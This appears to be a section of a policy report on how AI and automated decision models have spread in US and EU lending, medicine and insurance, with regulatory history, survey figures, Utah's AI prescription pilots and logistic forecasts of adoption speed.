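The CFPB's removal of the effects test from Regulation B in April 2026 matters more for machine learning than for scorecards. An analyst can train many models that predict almost equally well but lead lenders to refuse different people. FinRegLab found that automated searches could produce models with smaller gaps between groups, often with little loss of accuracy. Without the effects test, lenders outside the mortgage market have less legal reason to run such searches.

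### Supervisors' guidance on model risk

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on "model risk," the danger that a bank loses money or makes poor decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. The FDIC adopted the guidance for larger banks it supervises in 2017. It covered credit scores along with many other models, and asked banks to do three things to validate them:

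- check that the theory, data and assumptions behind a model are sound;
- monitor whether the model still works as conditions change;
- compare its predictions with what actually happened.

The guidance also called for "effective challenge," meaning critical review by people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. This applied even to models whose vendors kept the details secret.

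None of this prohibited machine learning. But a bank can check a scorecard's reasoning by reading a dozen rows of points, while checking a model with thousands of branches takes special tools and staff who understand them. Retraining adds to the work, because the bank may have to validate each new version. In October 2025 the OCC eased this burden for community banks by telling them that it did not require annual model validation and that they could fit their checks to their size and risks.

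Upstart's later dealings with the CFPB show how approval can tie a company to one version of its model. In 2022 it asked the CFPB to end its no-action letter, because it wanted to add new variables without waiting for the agency to review them.

### Regulation, small gains or the cost of switching

Nobody hurried to replace Classic FICO because newer scores hardly improved predictions, so lenders lost little by waiting. The small gains cannot explain the timing of the change, though. VantageScore 4.0 was no more accurate in September 2026 than when FHFA approved it in 2022, yet its share rose quickly once lenders could use it and sometimes get a lower fee.

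Regulation better explains the slow replacement of the old score since 2018 than in earlier years. Under the 2018 law and FHFA's four-stage process, a new model could not enter the market until officials had finished reviewing it. Before then, no law required the agencies to seek such approval, yet they had kept Classic FICO for more than a decade. Even after 2018, regulators did not cause all of the delay, since FHFA postponed the 2025 target at the industry's request. A regulator's order also opened the market to every lender.

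The expense and difficulty of switching explain the evidence best, provided that the difficulty includes getting many firms to move together. By 2000, Fannie Mae was running its own credit model inside Desktop Underwriter, a change it could make without asking insurers or investors to do anything. It kept using an outside score wherever other firms had to read the number. It therefore replaced the same kind of prediction at least 25 years earlier in its private software than in its dealings with the market.

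Lenders' own machine-learning models are more like Fannie Mae's private software. A card issuer can change its model without asking anyone else to change, so small gains and the cost of validation are more plausible explanations for any delay than coordination. Comparing banks with other lenders might separate the effect of small gains from that of validation costs, because FHFA noted in 2017 that nonbank lenders did not face the same supervision of their models. UWM and Rocket, which led the move to VantageScore, are not banks. But they also sell most of their loans, while many banks keep some mortgages and might have to run two processes side by side. Their lead is consistent with the guidance being a burden, but it doesn't show how large that burden was.

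## 2023 to 2026: how far AI has spread in banking, medicine and insurance

Most large US banks, insurers and health care companies were using AI in some part of their work by the end of 2025. Far fewer had given it authority to make decisions, and the surveys that report the fastest growth mostly measure use by staff.

### Business surveys and company filings

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In late April 2026, 19.8% had used it in some business function, and 23.0% expected to do so within six months. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 35.3% in late March. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and explains that they aren't comparable with older ones, because until October 2025 the survey asked only about AI used "in the production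 of goods and services." The share answering yes to that narrower question was 10% that month, up from about 3.7% two years earlier.

Businesses that answered the old question in October 2025 expected the share to reach 14% within six months. The April figure was almost six points higher, so much of the apparent doubling since October probably comes from the new wording. A bank whose staff use AI to draft letters could answer yes to the new question and no to the old one.

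Yu and colleagues studied the annual reports that S&P 500 companies file with the US securities regulator. They extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the report shows no current use of AI, and 2 means the company is exploring it. A score of 3 means the company uses AI in particular products or processes, but its report does not stress the financial effect. A score of 4 means the company runs AI in production and expects savings or revenue from it, and 5 means AI is central to its strategy. In 2025, 21% of companies scored 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022. About two-thirds of these high-scoring companies were technology firms.

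The study gives percentages for each industry. The table converts them into the numbers of companies that match.

| Industry group, 2025 | Companies | No use (1) | Exploring (2) | Pilot (3) | In production (4) | Central (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 13 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Insurance | 23 | 1 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Other financial firms | 41 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| Health care equipment and services | 35 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
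| Software and services | 30 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 21 |

Yu and colleagues place banks and insurers among the leaders of a second tier, behind technology companies, because so many of them scored 3, the pilot stage. Of the 13 banks, 11 were at that stage and only one had gone further. In health care, 11 of 35 companies had AI in production or at the center of their strategy. That group includes device makers and health insurers as well as hospital chains, so the figure does not show how many hospitals have got that far.

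US law forbids companies to mislead investors in these reports, which discourages exaggeration, but companies don't have to list all the AI they use. The insurer Everest scored 1 for 2024 because its report mentioned AI only as a source of regulatory costs, though its staff may have used AI. The ranking of industries is more reliable than any one company's score. It agreed fairly well with the Census answers for 2023 and 2024 (a correlation of 0.76) and better with 2025 payment records from Ramp, which handles companies' card spending and bills (0.87).

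Among technology firms from 2016 to 2025, average profit margins were lowest in the middle of the scale, at 12.4% for a score of 3, compared with 14.4% for a score of 1 and 17.4% for a score of 5. More profitable companies may have more money to spend on AI. But a dip at the pilot stage would also fit the experience of Loan Prospector's early users, who paid its fee and kept most of their old costs.

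### Banks: tools for staff

Moody's surveyed people who work in risk and compliance, checking for fraud, money laundering and rule breaches. *AI Adoption in Risk and Compliance* (deRitis, 2025) reports that 53% were using or trialing AI, up from 30% two years earlier. This is a share of people, and it doesn't separate those testing a tool from those relying on one. Moody's sells software for this work, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

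According to the survey, AI picked out suspicious transactions faster than manual review and cut the time to check customers' documents from days to hours. People still investigated the transactions and handled difficult cases, such as companies with obscure owners, and nearly all respondents thought human oversight was essential. Language models had spread fastest. Few companies used them two years earlier, but by late 2025 most encouraged staff to use them for a first review of documents and for drafting reports.

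Many organizations did not systematically measure whether their AI tools worked. Fair Isaac's customers had the same problem with credit scoring in the 1970s. deRitis also found that financial technology firms were moving faster than traditional banks, which have decades-old computer systems and stricter supervision.

These figures don't count loans that AI approved or refused. Banks have long used statistical scores to decide many small loans, so a language model would have to beat a method that is already cheap and well tested. It would also have to supply accurate reasons for every refusal under Regulation B. A language model can always write a plausible explanation, but it may not describe the real cause of the model's answer. deRitis writes that regulators and risk managers still struggle to accept systems whose reasoning they cannot see, which limits the use of such systems in high-stakes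 areas.

Some figures on automation look much higher. Anthropic sells businesses access to its Claude models to build into their own software. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified 77% of this use as automation, compared with about half of the conversations on Anthropic's website. But automation in that report means that the model completes a task with little back-and-forth, and the most common tasks were coding and office work. A bank could automate all its refusal letters in this sense without giving the model any say in who gets a loan.

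The same report suggests that some companies will need costly work on their data before they can use AI for complex tasks, because the model must have the right information about each case. With AI, a bank no longer has to code each record by hand, as Fair Isaac's staff did, but it still has to find the records and connect the systems that hold them.

### Medicine: 1,614 devices, most of which advise

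The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI devices authorized for sale in the United States. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 in the September 2026 version. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, dates the latest decision on the list to June 29 and puts the total at the end of 2025 at 1,451. That means the FDA added about 163 devices in the first half of 2026, a rate of about 326 a year. It authorized 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, and ten in the first ten years after the earliest approval in 1995. All these totals are approximate, because the FDA finds the devices by searching public summaries for AI terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

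About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study that found few devices in many specialties that do a large share of US clinical work. Scans share some features that made card applications suitable for scoring. They are numerous and come in a standard form, and a later diagnosis often shows whether the first reading was right.

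The list shows what companies may sell, which can be very different from what hospitals use. It does not record how many hospitals bought a device, how often doctors used it or who paid. In credit scoring, FICO scores were on sale for six years before the mortgage agencies asked lenders to use them. Clearance is also weak evidence that a device benefits patients. By July 2025, 96% of the devices had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

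Most of the devices only advise. A typical one marks a suspicious area on a scan or moves an urgent case up the queue, and a radiologist then decides. LumineticsCore is an exception, because in 2018 the FDA allowed it to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. The test has had its own US billing code since 2021, so a clinic can charge an insurer for a result from software alone.

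As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Doctors can still use generative AI to write up visits or handle paperwork. Software that does only this generally falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so hospitals can adopt it without FDA authorization. The AI tools with the least authority therefore face the lightest rules, and the FDA's count excludes them.

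In 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due October 19. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the agency proposes to test a system's competence on benchmarks, confirm it in clinical use, and monitor the system after sale in proportion to the risk. These are still proposals, but they came less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas lenders waited 19 years after the first commercial scorecard for an official definition of a sound scoring system.

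### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has gone furthest in testing whether AI can take over a doctor's decision. State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a company for one to three years. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there under such a waiver. The arrangement resembles the CFPB's 2017 letter to the lender Upstart, which also gave one company some assurance against legal action in return for data.

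In Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah, a patient confirms their identity on the company's website and answers a chatbot's questions about their medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and send the order to a pharmacy, or pass the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the program covers 191 common drugs, including birth control and psychiatric medication, but not injections or controlled substances. The system may not start or change a treatment.

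The system is meant to gain authority in stages. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary of the terms, a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can prescribe alone. Reviewers then check a sample of about 10% of cases. Seven months after the start, doctors were still reviewing every request.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the rest, which brought the share approved by at least one doctor to 97%. The system sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

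Out of every 100 requests, the system would have settled 72 by itself, including about two renewals that neither doctor accepted. It would also have sent about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily. Loan Prospector had the same kind of authority, since it could approve applications but not reject them.

These results are encouraging but do not show that the system is safe to use alone:

- The doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.
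- They judged each case from the information the chatbot had collected, so they could easily miss a question that it should have asked.
- Agreement with doctors does not show that patients did well. Countrywide's CLUES system, which copied underwriters, had the same weakness.
- Even if doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals of one class of drug, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the usual 95% standard.

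After findings that Doctronic's system was too cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Freddie Mac made a similar choice with Loan Prospector, which by 2000 accepted more loans even though this meant more delinquencies.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses rated disagreements between doctors and the system as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

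Doctors had little say in the decision. The members of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the program from news reports, and in the spring 11 of them called on the state to halt it. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the five specialists who oversee the program include no doctors. Utah has since set up a working group with the board. Credit managers in the 1960s could keep scoring out by not buying a scorecard, but Utah's doctors cannot keep the program out, because patients go straight to the website.

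It is also unclear who regulates the system. States license doctors, while the FDA oversees devices that affect medical decisions. Doctronic regards its software as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state regulation. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

In October 2026 Utah approved a one-year pilot that lets software from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by doctors. The headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) included the phrase "without direct human oversight", but WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must still review every case.

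Four companies had pilots in Utah by October 9, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026), and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots include physical therapy after childbirth and that the state has brought in outside evaluators. In its slides, the State of Utah asks advisers to help assess about 40 more proposals.

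Other states are following more slowly. Texas and Wyoming can also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. As of late 2026, the Utah pilots showed what one state would permit, and they covered a tiny share of US prescriptions.

### Insurance: pricing, claims and denials

Insurers trailed banks in the S&P 500 study. Fourteen of the 23 insurers were at the pilot stage, and six were still exploring AI. Part of the gap may come from how companies describe their work. Insurers have priced policies with statistics for generations, and they may not call an improved pricing model AI.

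An insurer can use AI to set prices, handle claims or spot fraud, and the law treats these uses differently. US states regulate premiums, and a few have barred any use of credit history in car insurance. A state could limit AI pricing models in the same way.

Claims are more sensitive, because a wrong refusal by a health insurer can leave a sick person without treatment. A California law passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025 bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make those decisions. The law does not stop insurers from approving care automatically.

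The California law, Doctronic's agreement and Loan Prospector all let software approve a request by itself but require a person to refuse one. This protects applicants and patients from wrongful refusals but does less to prevent wrongful approvals. A wrongful approval matters more for a drug than for a loan or a medical bill, because the patient bears the harm.

### The EU AI Act: credit scoring as a high-risk use

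The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on these uses. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes AI systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. The list also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but the insurance entry does not mention car insurance, home insurance or claims handling. The makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep a quality management system and have the systems assessed for conformity with the rules.

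These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. The EU had planned to start them on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as reported in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then set two new dates:

- **December 2, 2027** for the listed uses, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance
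- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices

According to the regulation, the deadline was delayed because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The EU published the change on July 24, nine days before the old deadline. Banks that had prepared on time had spent money early, while those that had waited lost nothing, so some banks may be slower to prepare for the 2027 date.

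The regulation also exempts systems already on the market before the deadline, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers may even keep selling more units of the same model without meeting the new requirements. A bank that starts using an AI credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives lenders a reason to buy before the deadline and not to improve the model later. A bank that retrains its model every year would have to judge whether each retraining counts as a significant change.

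The reach of the high-risk label is also an open question. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) devote separate sections to credit scoring and to life and health insurance. The law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if any one of its functions is. A supplier that markets a general assistant to banks would therefore have good reason to exclude credit decisions from its stated purposes. That would push general AI models toward advising staff and leave lending decisions to specialized models.

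The 2026 regulation makes it easier in one respect to build a fair model. It allows companies that develop or use AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

### Who could set the standard

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still have the influence over US home lending that they used in 1995. If either put a new kind of model into its underwriting software, thousands of lenders would rely on it at once. No loan buyer has similar influence over card, car and business lenders. Bank supervisors ask banks to validate their models but let them choose which models to use, so the guidance makes a poor choice riskier without making any one system the safe choice.

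State regulators have the most power over US insurers' methods, but it is mainly the power to prohibit a method. A state can ban a pricing factor or forbid automated denials. No regulator can make insurers nationwide adopt a new method, and each state's approval applies only in that state.

In medicine, several bodies each control part of the decision to adopt AI. The FDA decides which devices companies may sell, and has not yet authorized one that uses generative AI. Utah and other states can waive their own limits on who may prescribe. Medicare and private insurers decide which tests they will pay for. A hospital that buys a tool with no billing code has to recover the cost through savings, such as reduced staff time.

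Patients pay for Utah's services themselves. A Doctronic renewal costs about $4, and Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. These low prices let companies reach patients without waiting for insurance coverage, much as Fair Isaac's cheap generic scores reached lenders that could not afford a custom scorecard. This approach is less likely to work for expensive care, which few patients can pay for directly.

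Suppliers of electronic health records are also in a strong position because hospitals already use their software for daily work. A supplier that built an AI tool into its product would spare hospitals from connecting separate software, which was an obstacle for Loan Prospector's early users. The model it chose could then become the default at many hospitals.

Liability insurers may have the most influence over whether AI can make decisions itself. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems it causes. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says it is unclear whether a company behind an AI prescriber would have the same responsibility, because hardly anyone has asked the courts to decide. Doctronic says the malpractice policy it has for its AI is the first of its kind.

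An insurer that sells such policies would be in a similar position to Freddie Mac, which lost money when a loan went bad and so had good reason to find out which method predicted best. It could test AI systems and charge less to doctors who use the reliable ones. But Freddie Mac had records of how loans from thousands of lenders had turned out. Few patients have brought claims over AI decisions, so a malpractice insurer has little to base its prices on.

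## What the record implies for the speed of AI adoption

No published forecast appears to use the history of credit scoring to predict when AI will spread. Wall (2018) covered the history of credit bureaus and scores as well as machine learning, but gave no adoption speeds. He thought the test of the new models would be the next recession, when more borrowers default. Weinberg (2024), in *Computers, Credit, and Human Dignity*, drew lessons for machine learning from the scorecards of the 1970s, but they concern the treatment of applicants. Rona-Tas (2020) compared human and algorithmic predictions in three settings, including consumer credit and college admissions. He found that people often prefer human judgment, although psychologists have concluded that algorithms predict better.

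The record is detailed enough to measure adoption speeds directly. The fits and forecast dates below are our own calculations, except those taken from a source.

### A fast adoption and a slow one

Two dated adoption shares and a ceiling K are enough to fit the logistic curve. With shares s1 and s2 in years t1 and t2,

r = [ln(s2 / (K − s2)) − ln(s1 / (K − s1))] / (t2 − t1)

and growth from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39 / r years.

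In the annual reports that Johnson and Tzur-Ilan collected, Desktop Underwriter's share of Fannie Mae's purchases rose from 9% in 1997 to 56% in 2000, then leveled off near 60%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 62% has a growth rate r of (2.23 + 1.77) / 3 = 1.34, so the share took about 3.3 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. The curve gives 24% for 1998 and 44% for 1999, a little above the reported 22% and 39%. For Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, the same ceiling gives an r of 0.94, or 4.7 years, and the curve is within two points of the reported shares in both years.

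Both speeds depend on the assumed ceiling for usage. Freddie Mac had expected usage to settle at 80% to 85%, and a ceiling of 85% lengthens the growth period to 4.7 years for Desktop Underwriter and 7.7 years for Loan Prospector. A fair range for mortgages is therefore three to eight years.

No yearly figures exist for the earlier spread of scoring among large lenders, so any fit rests on assumed shares. If 5% of large lenders used scoring in 1960 and 70% in 1979, with a ceiling of 100%, then r is (0.85 + 2.94) / 19 = 0.20, and growth from 10% to 90% took about 22 years. The table shows this time under other assumptions.

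| Share of large lenders using scoring in 1960 | If 55% used it in 1979 | If 70% used it in 1979 | If 90% used it in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 years | 18 years | 14 years |
| 5% | 27 years | 22 years | 16 years |
| 10% | 35 years | 27 years | 19 years |

The 2% row matches the one lender in 50 that answered Fair Isaac's letters. The 1979 shares are all consistent with the Federal Reserve's statement that most of the largest lenders used scoring by the end of the decade. These are shares of firms, while the mortgage figures are shares of loans. Scoring was used in only 20% to 30% of credit decisions in 1979, so the gap between the two adoption speeds would be wider if both were measured by decisions.

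Small-business lending shows a similar split. Large banks took just under five years to go from 10% to 90%, and community banks about 20.

Estimates for AI vary almost as widely. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits logistic curves to several series. McKinsey's yearly company surveys from 2017 to 2025 give an r of 0.25, or about 18 years from 10% to 90%. AI-related job advertisements in the United States give an r of 0.13, or 34 years, but the fit is poor, and the advertisements measure demand for AI workers more than use of AI. One measure of AI's integration into business applications rose about eightfold in a year, which implies an r of 2.1, or two years.

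In two earlier surveys, AI use grew more slowly than automated underwriting did but much faster than the first scorecards. On the Census Bureau's old question, the share of businesses using AI in production rose from about 3.7% to 10% in two years, which gives an r of roughly 0.55 for any ceiling between 50% and 100%. Anthropic's figures for US employees who use AI at work, 20% in 2023 and 40% in 2025, give an r of 0.49 with a ceiling of 100%. At either rate, growth from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes eight or nine years.

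### A worked forecast: AI that settles insurance claims

This example assumes that at the end of 2026, an AI system settles 2% of car and home insurance claims without a person deciding, and that this share can reach at most 60%. The ceiling is close to the share of Freddie Mac's purchases that Loan Prospector settled by itself, about 53%, and it leaves people to handle refusals, large losses and disputes.

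The log-odds start at ln(2 / 58) = −3.37 and reach zero when the share is 30%, half the ceiling. At the large lenders' speed of 0.20 a year, that takes 3.37 / 0.20 = 16.8 years, until late 2043. The share reaches 54%, nine-tenths of the ceiling, in 2054.

Now suppose a standard-setter approves a system in mid-2028. The standard-setter might be a large reinsurer, which takes on part of other insurers' losses and so, like Freddie Mac, loses money when they use a bad method. By then the slow curve has reached only 2.7%. If adoption then grows as fast as Desktop Underwriter's did, the share passes 30% in late 2030 and 54% in 2032. The third row of the table assumes there is no standard-setter and adoption grows at the pace of the Census figures.

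| Assumption | Speed r | AI settles 30% of claims | AI settles 54% of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard-setter, speed of large lenders from 1960 to 1979 | 0.20 (range 0.13 to 0.32) | 2043 (2037 to 2053) | 2054 (2044 to 2071) |
| A standard-setter acts in mid-2028, speed of the mortgage agencies' software | 1.34 (range 0.57 to 1.46) | 2030 (2030 to 2033) | 2032 (2032 to 2037) |
| No standard-setter, speed of recent AI use by US businesses | 0.55 | 2033 | 2037 |

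The ranges come from the speeds fitted above. The starting share adds further error, mostly in the slow case. The slow curve would reach 30% in 2039 if AI settled 5% of claims at the end of 2026, and in 2047 if it settled 1%. With a standard-setter, the same difference in starting share moves the date by little more than a year.

Without a standard-setter, the date probably falls between 2033 and 2043. 2033 is too early because the Census counts any business that used AI in production, even though users of a method often keep the decision for themselves, as most community banks that looked at credit scores did. 2043 is too late because lenders in 1960 had only one small supplier, which built every scorecard by hand, while insurers can already buy AI.

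The forecast with a standard-setter assumes that insurers can start at once. The mortgage agencies already had their software on sale when they began pressing lenders to use scores in 1995, but VantageScore 4.0 took almost four years to go from FHFA's approval to general use. If insurers needed four years after 2028 to agree on data formats and contracts, adoption would reach 30% in 2034 and 54% in 2035, still well ahead of the slow curve.

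### When regulation sped scoring and when it slowed it

Regulation can change an adoption curve in three ways: it can shift the start, change the speed or set the ceiling.

Legal recognition helps firms that already want a method start using it sooner, but does little for other firms. Credit bureaus in India obtained legal certainty only around 2007, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, and the new private banks then adopted scoring quickly. State-owned banks had the same law but took far longer, and US mortgage lenders did not adopt scoring until long after Regulation B recognized it.

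Approval from a dominant buyer speeds up adoption. When the FICO score came out in 1989, lenders still needed persuading, and one promoter told Marketplace about many lunches spent explaining it to mortgage brokers. Two letters from the agencies in 1995 did more to persuade lenders. The agencies also influenced loans they did not buy. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that lenders often used the agencies' software for loans they did not intend to sell, because an "accept" showed that a loan met prime market standards. Some lenders ran every application through one system and underwrote by hand only those it did not accept.

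Approval can also slow adoption when it covers only one version of a method, as it did with Classic FICO and Upstart's lending model. European banks face a similar problem with the models that determine how much capital they must hold against losses. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a study of banks and their supervisors, reports that the first bank to use a new AI method must allow at least a year and a half for approval. Banks must also show experience with a model, which is hard when nobody has used the method before. The banks studied were running many pilots, but the gain in accuracy did not justify the effort of getting approval.

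The delay matters more when the technology improves quickly. If a supplier releases a better model every six months, a bank that waits 18 months for approval is three versions behind when it gets permission.

Adoption is slowest when many parties have to change together, as they did to replace Classic FICO. If five parties each have an independent 80% chance of being ready within a year, the chance that all five will be ready by then is about 33%.

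Finally, a ban limits how far adoption can go. Some states prohibit any use of credit history in car insurance, while California's health insurance law only restricts AI, which may still approve care.

A forecast of AI adoption should therefore depend most on whether a rule requires a firm to get permission once or for every new version, and on how many other parties have to change at the same time.

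### The case that AI will take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument for slow adoption in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In earlier work they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most used simple regression models with a few hand-picked characteristics, much like a scorecard. Few used random forests, and none used the transformer models behind modern AI. They conclude that adoption in these fields lags decades behind invention.

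"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI spreads slowly in high-stakes fields largely because of safety, since it is hard to predict how a complex model will fail. Its example is a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, which sells electronic health records. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the model relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

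Better AI methods do not remove this limit, because learning from real cases is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars also improve by collecting data as they drive, but each stage had to be safe enough before the next could begin, and the process took over two decades. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, and privacy rules limit what it can share, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to learn separately.

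The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued again in September 2025 that releasing a product to hundreds of millions of people is not the same as changing how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Institutions can also keep an old system at great cost, as air traffic control has done with equipment designed in the middle of the last century.

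Parts of this evidence are out of date. Lenders behind about a fifth of the mortgage bond market now use a score built partly with machine learning, and AI's effect on software engineering, which the essay called modest, is now large. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if it keeps improving, so a strong new model is not evidence against their thesis. They acknowledge that all of it might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

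The history of credit scoring supports the view that AI will spread slowly in high-stakes work, but it gives weaker support to safety as the reason. Large lenders took roughly two decades to adopt scoring even though no regulator was blocking them, and later lenders took about as long when nothing pushed them strongly to adopt it. In the 1960s, high prices and small expected savings held lenders back more than safety did. In mortgage lending, where mistakes are expensive, two buyers of these loans tested scoring on records of past loans and then cut the adoption time to a few years. A hospital with good records of past patients could run a similar test, which weakens the argument that learning in high-stakes work must always be slow.

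### The case for a faster spread

Several things that delayed scoring, such as the price of a custom scorecard, no longer apply. Anthropic says AI adoption has been fast because AI is useful for many tasks, runs on existing digital infrastructure, and requires little training, since people can just type or speak to it. VantageScore 4.0 also spread quickly through software that lenders already had.

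*Toward a new AI winter?* cites a 2025 study of staff and students at a US university in which AI adoption outpaced the usual benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. If the same factor applied to the large lenders, their growth would have taken a little over nine years instead of 22, which is close to the figures from the AI surveys. But the study covers only one university, where using a chatbot requires no license.

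In finance, the share of firms investing in AI rose from 59% in 2025 to 82% in 2026, according to a survey reported in the newsletter Arpitrage. The newsletter's *AI: A Normal Technology?* also reports a worldwide survey of 6,000 executives, in which 69% of firms used AI but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week.

AI may also help with its own adoption, which a scorecard could not do. Most of the work of building a scorecard was preparing the data, whereas an AI system can read the files, write the software that connects two databases and draft the validation report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2023 model by Davidson in which automating part of mental work speeds up the adoption of further automation. People who expect rapid change therefore argue that today's modest productivity figures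 are weak evidence about much more capable systems, which could overcome the obstacles to their own use. The 2026 review calls the current evidence mixed.

This argument is strong where adoption depends on work but weaker where it depends on permission, because an AI system cannot license itself, accept liability for a wrong decision or shorten the wait for patients' outcomes.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that the history of electricity may be no guide to AI, because earlier technologies gave people better tools to think and act with, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself. It cites AI's new mathematical proofs and software companies where engineers now write very little code by hand. But software firms can test a program in minutes and change how they write code without anyone's consent, while a mortgage lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake.

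The essay also argues that the slowness of institutions is evidence about them, not about AI, and it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion. That concedes the main point for a forecast about banks, hospitals and insurers, because the forecast has to predict how quickly those institutions adopt AI.

Part of the dispute comes from counting different things. The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor by citing a statistic that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. A reader pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used such models. Another commenter distinguished people's use of chatbots from how long AI agents take to gain control of real processes, and noted that some offices still want signed and faxed documents four decades after their staff began using email. Both sides could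 be right if most professionals use AI within a few years but its authority to make decisions grows at closer to the pace of the old scorecards.

### A narrow score and a general system

A credit score predicts one thing. A general AI system can read an applicant's documents, ask about gaps, assess the risk and write the letter, which should make it more valuable to a firm. The mortgage agencies' software sped up only underwriting, whereas a general system could speed up many of the other steps too. According to research by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, summarized by Arpitrage, a firm gains most if it can hand AI a long run of connected easy steps. If easy and hard steps alternate, the burden of handing the work back and forth can outweigh the savings.

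Regulators and firms approve AI systems for specific uses, not for general ability. A bank that validates a system for summarizing applications has not validated it for refusing them. Regulated firms will therefore probably adopt a general system separately for each use, quickly for drafting and checking and more slowly for decisions.

### Stable scores and changing models

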